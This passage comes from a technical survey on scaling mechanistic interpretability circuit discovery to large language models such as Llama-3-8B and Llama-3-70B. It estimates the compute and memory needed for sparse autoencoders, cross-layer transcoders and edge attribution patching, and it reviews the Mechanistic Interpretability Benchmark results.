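which is $(L+3)/4$ times as large. The table assumes 32,768 features in each dictionary. The training times assume 3 billion tokens, 6 FLOP per parameter per token and the same ideal rate as before.

| Dictionaries | Llama-3-8B, parameters | Llama-3-8B, training | Llama-3-70B, parameters | Llama-3-70B, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four SAEs in the residual stream | 1.1 billion | 13 GPU-hours | 2.1 billion | 27 GPU-hours |
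| One transcoder per layer | 8.6 billion | 110 GPU-hours | 43 billion | 540 GPU-hours |
| Three SAEs per layer | 26 billion | 320 GPU-hours | 129 billion | 1,600 GPU-hours |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 75 billion | 940 GPU-hours | 891 billion | 11,100 GPU-hours |

Running the model to produce the activations takes another 33 GPU-hours for Llama-3-8B and 290 for Llama-3-70B, more than training four SAEs.

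These dictionaries are fairly small compared with those of Marks and colleagues, who used 64 features for every entry of the activation vector. Their 19 SAEs for Pythia-70M had about 640 million parameters, nine times as many as the model. With 64 features per entry, three SAEs for each layer of Llama-3-8B would have 206 billion parameters in total. Marks and colleagues call SAE training the main bottleneck to applying their method to larger models.

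In 16-bit precision, the CLT in the table takes 150 gigabytes for Llama-3-8B and 1.8 terabytes for Llama-3-70B. Training takes 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser data, which comes to 1.2 terabytes for the 8B model and 14 terabytes for the 70B model. Not counting activations, that requires at least 16 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each for the 8B model and about 180 for the 70B model.

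The training data can take up even more storage. Ameisen and colleagues write the model's activations to disk and shuffle them at the token level, because training without shuffling gave much worse results. A CLT needs the input and output of every MLP, which is about 0.5 megabytes per token in Llama-3-8B, or 1.6 petabytes for 3 billion tokens. Refilling a small buffer during training, as Marks and colleagues did, avoids storing all the activations but shuffles the tokens less thoroughly.

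Using a finished CLT takes much less memory, because a program needs the decoder vectors of only the active features. For 2,000 active features in Llama-3-8B, these take about 270 megabytes. The program still has to apply all the encoders, which take 8.6 gigabytes, but it can load them one layer at a time.

### Reported training costs and open dictionaries

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the compute for CLTs on two of Google's open models, assuming that training uses half of an H100's peak rate:

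| Model | Features | Training tokens | Compute | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP | 3,844 |

If training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the larger CLT would have about 380 billion parameters, over 40 times as many as the model. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion tokens. If Haiku had the same depth and width as Gemma 2 9B, training this CLT would take 32 times as much compute, or roughly 120,000 H100-hours.

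A dictionary can be reused for any number of tasks, but Edge Pruning needs a new search for each one, and each of its two searches in CodeLlama-13B took 1,120 GPU-hours. At that rate, four searches would use more compute than the estimated 3,844 GPU-hours for the dictionary. But the two methods produce different results, since Edge Pruning finds a circuit for a whole dataset and an attribution graph explains one token in one prompt.

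Ameisen and colleagues found that, despite their extra decoders, CLTs did at least as well as single-layer transcoders for the same training compute, because they needed far fewer features. They also note that skipping the decoders of inactive features, which they had not implemented, might reduce the arithmetic by a factor of up to $L/2$, or 16 for Llama-3-8B. Communication would then be more likely to limit the speed, since a CLT needs $L$ times as much network bandwidth per GPU as single-layer transcoders.

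Researchers can use published dictionaries instead of training their own. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* builds attribution graphs for models with existing transcoders and lets users change feature activations to test the results. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced open CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, along with a version of the library that uses less memory. SAEs are available for larger models. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) report in *CircuitSteer* that they could not test their method on a 70-billion-parameter model because public SAE collections that cover several layers stop at 27 billion parameters.

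### Using fewer or smaller dictionaries

A researcher who only wants to know which information the model carries forward needs only a few SAEs. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report, describes experiments with four SAEs in the residual stream, about ten layers apart. Each SAE receives all the information that later layers use, because that information has to pass through the stream. By comparison, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers would require 240 SAEs at three per layer.

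The researchers trained a mask over the features, as Edge Pruning does over edges, and replaced the features outside the circuit with their average values. Like node pruning, the method doesn't need a separate input for every head. The researchers also left out error nodes, so information that the SAEs failed to capture could not pass through unnoticed.

One of the resulting circuits recovered 95% of the model's performance with fewer than 20 features. Circuits chosen by masks needed fewer features than those chosen by gradient scores on every task, although the difference was small for subject–verb agreement. In a task about Python dictionaries, the model had to predict either the value stored under a name or an error message if the name was not a key. Circuits chosen by gradient scores never recovered half of the model's performance on this task.

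The circuit for this task relied on features that detect repeated tokens, which suggested a weakness. To test it, the researchers gave the model a dictionary in which "Ethan" appeared as a value instead of a key, and asked for the entry under "Ethan". The model should have predicted an error, but it gave that a probability of only 8% and gave the start of a number 66%. This result supports the explanation better than a faithfulness score alone, because the circuit led to a correct prediction about the full model.

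Such a circuit doesn't show where or how the model computes anything. On the Mary-and-John task, the circuits had to include a separate feature for each name in every SAE to carry that name to the output, even if the layers in between did nothing with it. This made the circuits too large to interpret easily.

A dictionary can also be very small if it only has to help locate heads. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* reports training an SAE with about 200 features on 10 examples of a task. The method then identifies heads whose most active feature differs between prompts with a correct answer and prompts without one. The process usually took less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 small and less than a minute on GPT-2 XL. But the resulting circuits consist of heads, so interpreting each part remains a problem.

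Dictionaries may also be unnecessary for some purposes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits are already sparse when neurons are the units. Ameisen and colleagues likewise expect attribution graphs made of neurons to be useful, although they consider transcoder features easier to interpret. Using neurons avoids both the training a dictionary requires and the reconstruction error it introduces.

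### Connecting features by direction

Saadatinia and colleagues look for features to steer a model away from behaviours such as toxic language. Their method, CircuitSteer, uses only forward passes. It connects a feature in one SAE to a feature in the next if both are active on the same prompt and the cosine similarity of their directions is above 0.10. It keeps the 30 connections most specific to the unwanted behaviour.

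For 500 examples in Gemma-2-2B, this took about 38 seconds and 10 to 12 gigabytes of memory on one A100. The model had four SAEs with 16,384 features each. Comparing every feature in one SAE with every feature in the next gives 268 million pairs, and storing their cosine similarities takes about 1 gigabyte in 32-bit precision. With 262,144 features per SAE, storing them would take 275 gigabytes, so comparing only active features becomes essential.

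The method runs quickly because it establishes little about each edge. The SAEs in Gemma-2-2B were six layers apart, and the residual stream can carry a vector across those layers unchanged. Two features with similar directions may therefore represent the same information at two points, with no computation connecting them. Saadatinia and colleagues say that their criteria only approximate causal influence, and point instead to experiments in which they removed parts of the method.

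Those experiments gave mixed results. In Gemma-2-2B, only the full method reduced agreement with a user's stated opinion without damaging the text. For toxic language in the same model, however, dropping the requirement for similar directions slightly increased the effect, from 0.075 to 0.088. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering at a single layer reduced agreement with the user more than the full method did.

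### Errors in the replacement model

A circuit of features is only as complete as the dictionary. In Pythia-70M, the SAEs of Marks and colleagues left only 1% to 15% of the variance unexplained, but replacing the residual stream at a single layer with its reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.24 to 0.58. Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for an 18-layer research model reproduced the model's most likely next token on only 50% of test prompts, though the test excluded tokens that the model predicted with high confidence.

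Adding the errors back makes the output match but leaves part of the computation unexplained. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a harmful request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors. The researchers could not trace why the model refused.

Error nodes can also make a worse SAE look better. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that a worse SAE puts more information into its single error node, so a circuit can reach the same faithfulness with fewer nodes. Marks and colleagues defend error nodes as a way to account for everything the features miss. They observed that errors accounted for a smaller share of the total effect with better SAEs, so reporting that share alongside the circuit's size would reveal the problem.

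A transcoder can reproduce a model's activations while computing them differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model of logical operations, where a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of single steps. If a model derives B from A in an early layer and C from B in a later one, a CLT feature for A can write both B and C directly. This needs one active feature instead of two, so the sparsity penalty favours it. The property that makes CLT graphs simpler can therefore also remove real intermediate steps. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary.

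Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) uses the same mechanisms as the model. They hope that training the CLT to match every layer, not just the final output, reduces the problem, and they check their explanations by changing features in the real model. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later. Most of their individual checks were coarse, since they changed whole groups of features and looked only at the direction of the effect.

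### What frozen attention leaves out

Attribution graphs show what information attention moves between tokens, but not why the model attends to those tokens. In the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output but omits the crucial step, in which the model attends to "Sally" because the word before it was also "Aunt".

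The same happened with a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because of a feature marking that option as correct, but not how the model had matched the option to the question. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose case studies in which attention was not central to the computation, and that in many other cases the graphs were essentially useless.

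The Mary-and-John task is probably one of those cases, because fixed attention patterns hide the effect of the S-inhibition heads, as they do in information flow routes.

Explaining the attention patterns would bring back the quadratic growth that sparse features avoid. The match between a query and a key depends on pairs of features, one at each position. With 100 active features per position, a 20-token prompt in Llama-3-8B could have up to 2 billion combinations of a head, two positions and two features. Ameisen and colleagues suggest training dictionaries for the attention layers as well, which would take more compute. Until such dictionaries exist, a head-level search with separate query and key edges is better suited to tasks that depend on where the model attends.

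## Fitting a large model and its activations into memory

Suppose a researcher wants to score all 39.7 million edges of Llama-3-70B with EAP, using 200 pairs of 64-token prompts and GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The arithmetic would take less than a minute at the ideal rate used earlier, but the run also has to fit into memory. That requires three GPUs if the program is written carefully, but could require a hundred if it isn't.

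The careful program follows the usual EAP procedure, with three measures to save memory:

1. It loads the weights in 16-bit precision, spreads them over the GPUs and freezes them.
2. It scores one pair of prompts at a time and keeps only the weights and a running score table between pairs.
3. During the backward pass, it discards each layer's gradients as soon as it has scored the edges into that layer.

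### The memory budget

The table compares this program with a simpler one that gives every head's query, key and value input its own copy of the residual stream and stores all gradients until the backward pass ends. The figures are estimates in gigabytes, based on the per-token sizes given earlier.

| Item | Careful program, one pair at a time | Simple program, one pair at a time | Simple program, all 200 pairs at once |
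|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Source differences | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1,090 |
| Ordinary activations for the backward pass | 1.7 | 1.7 | 350 |
| Separate copies of the residual stream | – | 16 | 3,220 |
| Gradients at node inputs | 0.2 | 16 | 3,240 |
| Score table | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 148 | 180 | 8,040 |

The program also needs working space for the GPU driver and temporary results. For example, a matrix multiplication may first make a reordered copy of the differences, which takes another 5.5 gigabytes. With 10 to 15 gigabytes of working space, the careful program needs about 160 gigabytes in total. Two cards have a nominal capacity of exactly 160 gigabytes, which leaves no room for an uneven split, so the program realistically needs three.

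The simple program also fits on three cards if it processes one pair at a time, but it needs at least 101 cards to process all 200 pairs in one batch. The same mistake of processing all the pairs at once inflated EAP's memory use in Haider and colleagues' comparison.

### Frozen weights and small batches

PyTorch, the library most researchers use, normally computes and keeps a gradient for every weight during the backward pass. For this model, those gradients would take another 140 gigabytes, and EAP doesn't use them. Freezing the weights saves this memory without changing the scores. EAP doesn't train the weights, so it also doesn't need an optimiser such as Adam, whose running averages would take about 560 gigabytes more.

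A program that freezes every weight has to mark the token vectors as requiring a gradient, because PyTorch records a computation for the backward pass only if at least one of its inputs requires one.

Some methods also load the model twice. Haider and colleagues keep one copy for pruning and another to supply the full model's predictions. For Llama-3-70B, the two copies would take 280 gigabytes. A program can avoid the second copy by running the full model first and storing its predictions. Storing only those for the last token takes half a megabyte per prompt in 32-bit precision.

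Processing one pair at a time doesn't change the result either, because each score is an average over pairs, but it uses the GPU less efficiently. Each pass reads all the weights from GPU memory, which takes an H100 about 0.04 seconds, while the arithmetic of a forward pass on 64 tokens takes about 0.02 seconds. With two pairs per batch, the two times are roughly equal, so larger batches add little speed on this model.

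### Storing less for each pair

Scoring layer by layer saves about 16 gigabytes of memory per pair and adds no arithmetic. The program attaches a function called a hook to each layer, and the hook runs whenever the computation reaches that layer. It takes the layer's gradients, computes the scores of all edges into the layer and then lets PyTorch free the gradients.

With activation checkpointing, the program stores only the residual stream at the start of each layer and recomputes the rest of the layer during the backward pass. This reduces the ordinary activations from 1.7 gigabytes to about 0.1 gigabytes, but the additional forward pass adds about 13% to the total arithmetic. Checkpointing is hardly worthwhile for 64-token prompts in a careful program. In the simple program, it also reduces the copies of the residual stream from 16 gigabytes to 0.2 gigabytes, because only one layer's copies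 exist at a time.

Checkpointing doesn't reduce the memory taken up by the source differences, because computing a late layer's scores requires the differences from all earlier layers. It can also introduce an error because forward hooks run again during the recomputation, so a hook that subtracts the clean output from the stored corrupted one would subtract it twice.

The differences can be stored in much less memory. A head in Llama-3-70B first computes a vector with 128 entries, and a fixed matrix then expands it to the 8,192 entries of the residual stream. If the program stores the short vectors and expands them again when it needs them, the differences take 0.17 gigabytes per pair instead of 5.5. The repeated expansion adds roughly 40% to the arithmetic, but the job could then fit on two cards.

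Many differences are also exactly zero. Each token in these models can only use information from itself and earlier tokens, so the clean and corrupted runs are identical before the first token that differs. In the Mary-and-John pair, that is the tenth of 14 tokens, so the program only has to store differences for the last five. Omitting the earlier positions doesn't work if the replacement values are averages over other prompts.

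Shortening the prompts reduces the memory used by everything except the weights and the score table. In the careful program, going from 64 to 32 tokens saves only about 3.6 gigabytes, but going from 1,000 to 500 saves about 56. However, a shorter prompt can change the task, for example if it leaves out solved examples.

### Splitting the model among GPUs

The simplest way to use three cards is to give each one about 27 consecutive layers. The cards then exchange only the residual stream at two points, about a megabyte each time for a 64-token prompt. But if the cards process one pair at a time, each has to wait for the previous one, so two of the three are always idle.

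EAP moves more data between cards than an ordinary run, because edges connect layers on different cards. The program can copy the source differences to the cards with later layers, which moves about 5.5 gigabytes per pair, or send the gradients to the cards with earlier layers, which moves about 16 gigabytes. Copying the differences moves less data, but the last card then has to hold all of them.

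Tensor parallelism instead divides every weight matrix, so all cards work on the same layer at once. This is faster for a single prompt, but the cards have to add up their partial results after every attention layer and every MLP, which is 160 times per forward pass in Llama-3-70B. The attention heads also have to divide evenly among the cards. Llama-3-70B has 8 key-value heads per layer, so four cards are the practical choice rather than three.

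Each attention head stays whole on one card, which suits a search over heads. But each card computes only part of an MLP's output, so a hook that records the output must run after the cards have added up their parts. If it runs earlier, it stores only one card's part and the scores are wrong.

Neither way of splitting the model reduces the total memory the weights need. The Edge Pruning search on CodeLlama-13B combined splitting with checkpointing and still used 32 GPUs.

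### Moving data to CPU memory

A program can also keep data in the computer's main memory, which is larger than GPU memory but much slower for the GPU to access. The following estimates assume a transfer rate of 50 gigabytes per second between the two.

Moving one pair's differences to main memory takes about 0.1 seconds. Bringing them back takes much longer if the program fetches all earlier differences again for every layer, which adds up to 215 gigabytes per pair and about 14 minutes for the whole job. It is better to keep the differences on the GPU and move data that each pass needs only once.

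The weights meet this condition. If they stay in main memory and the program loads one layer at a time, a single GPU could score the edges of a 70-billion-parameter model. The software must also load the weights again for the backward pass, which tools designed for inference may not do. The transfers take at least 2.8 seconds per pass, or 28 minutes for all 200 pairs. With four pairs per batch, they take about 7 minutes in total, and the GPU needs roughly 33 gigabytes plus working space.

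### Values that fast software never stores

Software for running language models is fast partly because it doesn't write intermediate results to memory. An ordinary attention layer joins the short vectors of all heads and multiplies them by one large matrix, so it never computes each head's contribution separately. One large multiplication can also produce the queries, keys and values of all heads from the same input, in which case a program can't give one head's query a different input from another's.

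Fast attention kernels (the small programs that run on the GPU) hide even more of the intermediate values. NVIDIA's *Memory Optimizations* explains that FlashAttention computes attention in small blocks to reduce traffic between the GPU's main memory and its fast on-chip memory. It never writes out the full table of attention weights. EAP between heads doesn't need that table, because gradients can pass through the kernel, but AtP*, attribution graphs and edges between token positions do need the weights.

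Without such a kernel, the attention weights of Llama-3-70B take 42 megabytes for a 64-token prompt and 10 gigabytes for 1,000 tokens. NVIDIA's NeMo framework uses FlashAttention by default, but users can turn it off, which uses little extra memory for short prompts.

Storing separate query, key and value inputs for each attention head takes far more memory, because every layer of Llama-3-70B then needs 192 copies of the residual stream. For a 64-token prompt, these copies take 16 gigabytes in total. Storing the inputs for shared keys and values only once reduces this to 80 copies per layer and 6.7 gigabytes. Using one input per head for its query, key and value takes 5.4 gigabytes.

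### Libraries and hosted models

TransformerLens is a widely used library for reading and changing a model's internal values. Its *Hooked Transformer Config*, which describes the settings of the library's older loader, lists the options for separate head inputs and outputs as off by default to save memory. The published EAP-IG code builds on this loader and requires both options, so it uses the extra memory by default.

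The older TransformerLens loader rebuilds each model inside the library. It can distribute layers across several GPUs and load Llama models in 4-bit precision. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced a replacement that wraps the original model instead and supports 48 architectures. At its release in April 2026, the new loader could not split a model across GPUs, but Larson planned to add this within about three months.

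TransformerLens' new loader has options for splitting a model across GPUs and limiting the memory used on each, according to the *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*. The TransformerLens migration guide still describes loading on several GPUs as unresolved, but it appears to be out of date. Users can also choose which activations to store and move them to main memory.

Both loaders default to 32-bit precision, which doubles the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model to 280 gigabytes and requires four cards just to hold them. The new loader can't start a forward pass at a later layer, so exact patching can't save computation by skipping the layers before the tested edge. For several DeepSeek models, the compatibility layer doesn't provide separate query, key and value inputs.

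The new loader accepts models that the user has loaded in lower precision. At 4-bit precision, Llama-3-70B takes about 35 gigabytes, so the careful program could run on one GPU. But the scores would apply to the compressed model, and rounding can distort small effects, as experiments with PAHQ showed for ACDC.

Researchers without enough GPUs can use a hosted model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) introduced a library, NNsight, that records a researcher's planned operations, and a service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), that runs them on shared GPUs. NDIF keeps models loaded and uses tensor parallelism for very large ones, such as Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights take about 810 gigabytes in 16-bit precision.

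Access requires a free key from NDIF, which hosts several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models. Users can request other models, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. For edge scoring, the dot products should run on the server, because the finished table for Llama-3-70B takes 159 megabytes, while the differences for 200 pairs take 1.1 terabytes. A researcher should check in advance whether the hosted model allows backward passes and how much memory one request may use, because both determine whether EAP can run.

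Fast inference software is less suitable for circuit discovery. *vLLM-Lens*, which describes an add-on to the inference engine vLLM, reports speeds 8 to 44 times those of existing alternatives on a single GPU, but expects a planned version of NNsight to close the gap. The add-on supports several ways of splitting a model across machines, but it is intended for reading and steering activations during inference, whereas EAP needs gradients. The paper also describes it as less flexible than NNsight or TransformerLens.

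### A memory limit on GPT-2

Memory can restrict studies of models far smaller than 70 billion parameters. *Discursive Circuits* (Miao and Kan, 2025) studied how GPT-2 medium, which has about 355 million parameters, handles relations such as cause and contrast between sentences. A prompt lists two endings, "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed", followed by "Bob is hungry so". Replacing "so" with "but" should change which ending the model chooses.

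They ran EAP with the auto-circuit library on 48-gigabyte GPUs. One relation took about a minute with 32 examples, so running all 13 relations in their main dataset five times each would take about an hour. They used a batch size of 1 because patching needs a lot of memory. For GPT-2 large, which has about 774 million parameters, they used 80-gigabyte A100s and the same batch size.

The method itself may not have required such small batches. About 200 edges, which Miao and Kan put at 0.2% of the model's connections, were enough for roughly 90% faithfulness. That percentage suggests that the graph had one input per head, which would give it 80,965 edges in GPT-2 medium. In such a graph, the differences, head inputs and gradients take about 5 megabytes per token in 32-bit precision, or half a gigabyte for a 100-token prompt. The software probably used the rest of the memory to store other values,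 though longer prompts would also raise the estimate.

Miao and Kan chose GPT-2 medium partly because its memory requirements were manageable, but the model could not do the task. Even after training on a related sentence-completion task, it chose the right ending for only 46% of the original prompts and 58% of the changed ones. Training on the task itself raised both to 80%. The circuits they found therefore come from a model trained specifically for the task and may not resemble those of a larger model that can do it without such training. Miao and Kan expect methods that use less memory to be crucial for studying models such as Llama.

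### Signs of a faulty run

An out-of-memory error halfway through a dataset often means the program has reached an unusually long prompt. Running the longest pair first exposes the problem within seconds. If memory use rises after every pair even though the prompts are the same length, the program is probably keeping data from earlier pairs. A common cause is adding scores to the table without detaching them from the computation graph, which prevents PyTorch from freeing the activations used to compute them.

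Rounding can produce scores of exactly zero, even in 16-bit precision. In bfloat16, activations of 16 and 16.05 both round to 16, so the difference between the two runs disappears. The other common 16-bit format, float16, is more precise but turns very small gradients into zero. Multiplying the metric by 1,000 before the backward pass, and dividing the scores by 1,000 afterwards, can prevent this.

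Rounding can also affect the score table. In bfloat16, adding 0.003 to a total of 1 leaves it at 1, so many small contributions can be lost. A 32-bit table avoids this. A researcher can check whether the activations also need more precision by repeating a few pairs in 32-bit on a smaller model from the same family. Some zeros are correct, however, because an edge should score zero when its source has the same value in both runs.

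If the scores change noticeably with the batch size, padding is one likely cause. Shorter prompts in a batch receive filler tokens, which change the results if the model attends to them or counts them as positions. The replacement values are another possible cause. Miao and Kan mention using the batch mean, which can differ between a batch of one prompt and a batch of 32.

The final average can also be wrong if the batches differ in size. If a program divides 200 pairs into batches of 32, the last batch has only 8. Averaging the seven batch averages then gives each of those 8 pairs four times the weight of any other pair.

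A simple test is to score eight pairs one at a time and then as a single batch. The results should agree closely but not exactly, because the software may use different kernels for the two batch sizes, which round slightly differently.

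## Extracting a circuit from the scores and checking it

EAP and EAP-IG each assign a score to all 1.59 million edges in Llama-3-8B. The researcher must then choose which edges to keep and run the resulting circuit to check whether it reproduces the model's behaviour. Selecting the edges takes a fraction of a second if the program keeps the highest scores, but running the circuit often takes more compute than the scoring.

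### From scores to a circuit

The simplest rule is to sort the edges by score and keep the top $n$, but some of these edges may have no path to the output within the circuit. Suppose the edge from an S-inhibition head to a name mover ranks 90th, but the name mover's highest-ranked outgoing edge, to the output, ranks 101st. A circuit of 100 edges then includes a connection that can't affect the answer.

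To avoid this, a program can grow the circuit from the output:

1. Start with the output node alone.
2. Look at all unused edges that lead into a node already in the circuit, and add the one with the highest score.
3. Add the node this edge comes from.
4. Repeat until the circuit has $n$ edges.

Every edge now leads to the output, but some may have no connection back to the input. A head with no incoming edges in the circuit receives only corrupted values, so it produces its corrupted output and its outgoing edges change nothing. The program can delete such edges afterwards.

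Wu and Barez timed both methods on Llama-3.2-1B, after the scoring was finished. (They call the first method greedy, while Mueller and colleagues use that word for the second.)

| Edges kept | Top-scoring edges | Grown from the output |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | under 0.1 s | 24 s |
| 100,000 | under 0.1 s | 275 s |
| 300,000 | under 0.1 s | 730 s |

On three GPT-2 small tasks, the two methods gave similarly faithful circuits, so the faster one is usually the better choice.

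Growing the circuit took 2.4 to 2.7 milliseconds per edge at every size, which suggests that the program searched the whole score table at each step. If so, keeping the same share of edges would take about three and a half hours for Llama-3-8B and three months for Llama-3-70B. A priority queue, a data structure that keeps the best candidate ready, would reduce these times to minutes. Even without one, extracting a 5,000-edge circuit from Llama-3-8B would take only about 50 seconds.

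Information flow routes do need the connected search. The scores of the edges into each node add up to 1, so an edge into an unimportant head can outrank an edge into an important one.

A researcher also has to decide whether to rank edges by signed score or by absolute value. Ranking by signed score favours edges that help the model give the correct answer, while ranking by absolute value also keeps edges with a strong negative effect, such as those from the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

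### Running the circuit on new prompts

To measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers run the full model on a corrupted prompt and store every node's output. They then run the clean prompt through the circuit, using the stored values for all edges outside it. They compare the result with the full model's answer and repeat the test for circuits of other sizes.

The test should use different prompts from the search, because a circuit can fit accidental features of the prompts used to find it. Mueller and colleagues generate their private test prompts for the Mary-and-John task from names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

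Testing nine circuit sizes takes eleven forward passes per prompt: one clean, one corrupted and one for each circuit. EAP takes three passes. Each circuit pass also takes more compute than an ordinary pass, because every head receives its own mixture of clean and corrupted inputs. The table gives the estimated compute in billions of FLOP per token, assuming that the program multiplies every edge by a mask of 0 or 1.

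| Computation | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring with EAP | 77 | 1,210 |
| Scoring with EAP-IG, five steps | 337 | 5,630 |
| Testing nine circuit sizes | 293 | 7,390 |

The difference grows when the test uses more prompts than the scoring. If a researcher scores the edges on 200 prompts and tests the circuits on 1,000, the test takes 19 times as much compute as EAP for Llama-3-8B and about 30 times as much for Llama-3-70B. The test still takes only about 15 seconds for the 8B model and 6 minutes for the 70B model, assuming 20-token prompts and the ideal rate used earlier. It also takes much less memory than Edge Pruning because it needs no backward pass.

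Wu and Barez's timings on Llama-3.2-1B are consistent with this. Finding and testing a circuit for one exam question took 4.3 seconds with five EAP-IG steps. Each additional step took about 0.23 seconds in their longest runs, so the five gradient steps probably took a little over a second. The remaining three seconds include building and testing the circuit.

The compute required is proportional to the number of circuit sizes tested. A researcher who only wants a circuit small enough to interpret doesn't need to test one with half the model's edges.

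### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) applies this test to many methods under the same conditions. It covers GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are the Mary-and-John task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and easy and hard sets of school science questions.

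The benchmark tests circuits with 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the edges, and adds the complete model as the tenth size. If $f(\mathcal{C}_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, the two metrics are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)\big|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is high when the circuits do the task well. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is zero when the circuits match the full model. Mueller and colleagues rank edges by signed score for CPR and by the score's absolute value for CMD. Testing one method on all of Llama-3.1-8B's public test prompts takes about 43,000 circuit runs.

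Both metrics give very little weight to small circuits, because sizes up to 1% make up only a hundredth of the range, while sizes from 50% to 100% make up half. A method could fail completely at every size up to 1%, match the model from 2% upwards, and still have a CMD of about 0.014. In Llama-3-8B, 1% is about 16,000 edges, so a CMD near zero is almost no evidence of how well a method does on circuits small enough for a person to read.

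Each cell of the table gives the CMD followed by the CPR for Llama-3.1-8B on the public test prompts. Random edges score almost exactly 0.75 and 0.25, which are the values a method would get if every circuit up to half the model had a faithfulness of zero.

| Method | Mary and John | Arithmetic | Colours | Science, easy | Science, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.01 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 0.55 | 0.09 / 1.00 | 0.11 / 0.80 | 0.18 / 0.82 |
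| EAP with average values | 0.04 / 0.98 | 0.07 / 0.35 | 0.16 / 0.13 | 0.28 / 0.34 | 0.20 / 0.80 |
| EAP-IG, mixing inputs | 0.01 / 2.08 | 0.00 / 0.99 | 0.14 / 1.05 | 0.11 / 1.04 | 0.22 / 0.98 |
| EAP-IG, mixing activations | 0.01 / 1.60 | 0.00 / 0.98 | 0.13 / 0.79 | 0.30 / 0.71 | 0.37 / 0.63 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.29 / 0.26 | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.32 / 1.69 | 0.69 / 0.26 | 0.69 / 0.26 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.19 / 0.42 | 0.18 / 0.39 | 0.33 / 1.87 | 0.67 / 0.26 | 0.67 / 0.26 |
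| Information flow routes | 0.83 / 0.09 | 0.22 / 0.89 | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.64 / 0.36 | 0.76 / 0.24 |
| Random edges | 0.74 / 0.25 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.74 / 0.26 | 0.74 / 0.26 | 0.74 / 0.25 |

Plain EAP did about as well on CMD as the usual version of EAP-IG, which takes over four times as much compute. But on the private test prompts, EAP's CMD for the easy science questions rose to 0.20, compared with 0.10 for EAP-IG. EAP-IG also had a higher CPR on all five tasks, perhaps because CPR depends on getting the sign of each score right. The version of EAP-IG that mixes activations repeats its steps for each of the 32 layers but did much worse on the science questions.

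A CPR of 2.08 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits favour the correct name about twice as strongly as the full model does, because they leave out edges that lower the model's score. It doesn't mean that they are twice as faithful, so CMD is the better metric for a researcher who wants to explain the model's actual behaviour.

Selecting whole nodes did badly on most tasks, partly because the benchmark counts all of a selected node's outgoing edges toward the circuit's size. EAP may have done worse with average values because the test used corrupted values instead.

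Wu and Barez object to the corrupted prompts for the multiple-choice questions, which change details such as the option labels (from A, B, C and D to 1, 2, 3 and 4, for instance). They argue that the resulting circuits mostly contain edges for matching labels. A good score on the science questions may therefore show little about how the model recalls or applies science.

Three methods have no results for Llama-3.1-8B. Mueller and colleagues left out exact edge patching and optimal ablation (which learns a fixed replacement value for each component by gradient descent) because they took more than a week. The third, uniform gradient sampling, needed more than 80 gigabytes of GPU memory on the larger models even with one example per batch.

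By the lower of the earlier estimates, 70 GPU-hours, a very efficient program might have tested every edge within a week. It still might not have scored best, since exact patching had a much worse CMD than EAP-IG on the Mary-and-John task in Qwen-2.5 (0.49 versus 0.02). Mueller and colleagues suggest that this was because they used too few examples for exact patching, which is slow, and because testing edges individually misses their combined effects.

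### What the shared task changed

In 2025, the organisers of the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to submit new methods to the benchmark. Three teams entered the part on circuits. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores and changed only how to select edges from them. They combined three techniques:

- Bootstrapping repeats the scoring on random resamples of the data and removes edges whose sign is uncertain. In two small models, 9.1% and 6.5% of edges changed sign across ten samples.
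- A positive–negative ratio reserves part of the circuit for edges with positive scores. With a ratio of 0.6 and 1,000 edges, the program takes the 600 highest positive scores and then the 400 largest remaining scores of either sign.
- Integer linear programming looks for the connected circuit with the highest total score, rather than adding one edge at a time.

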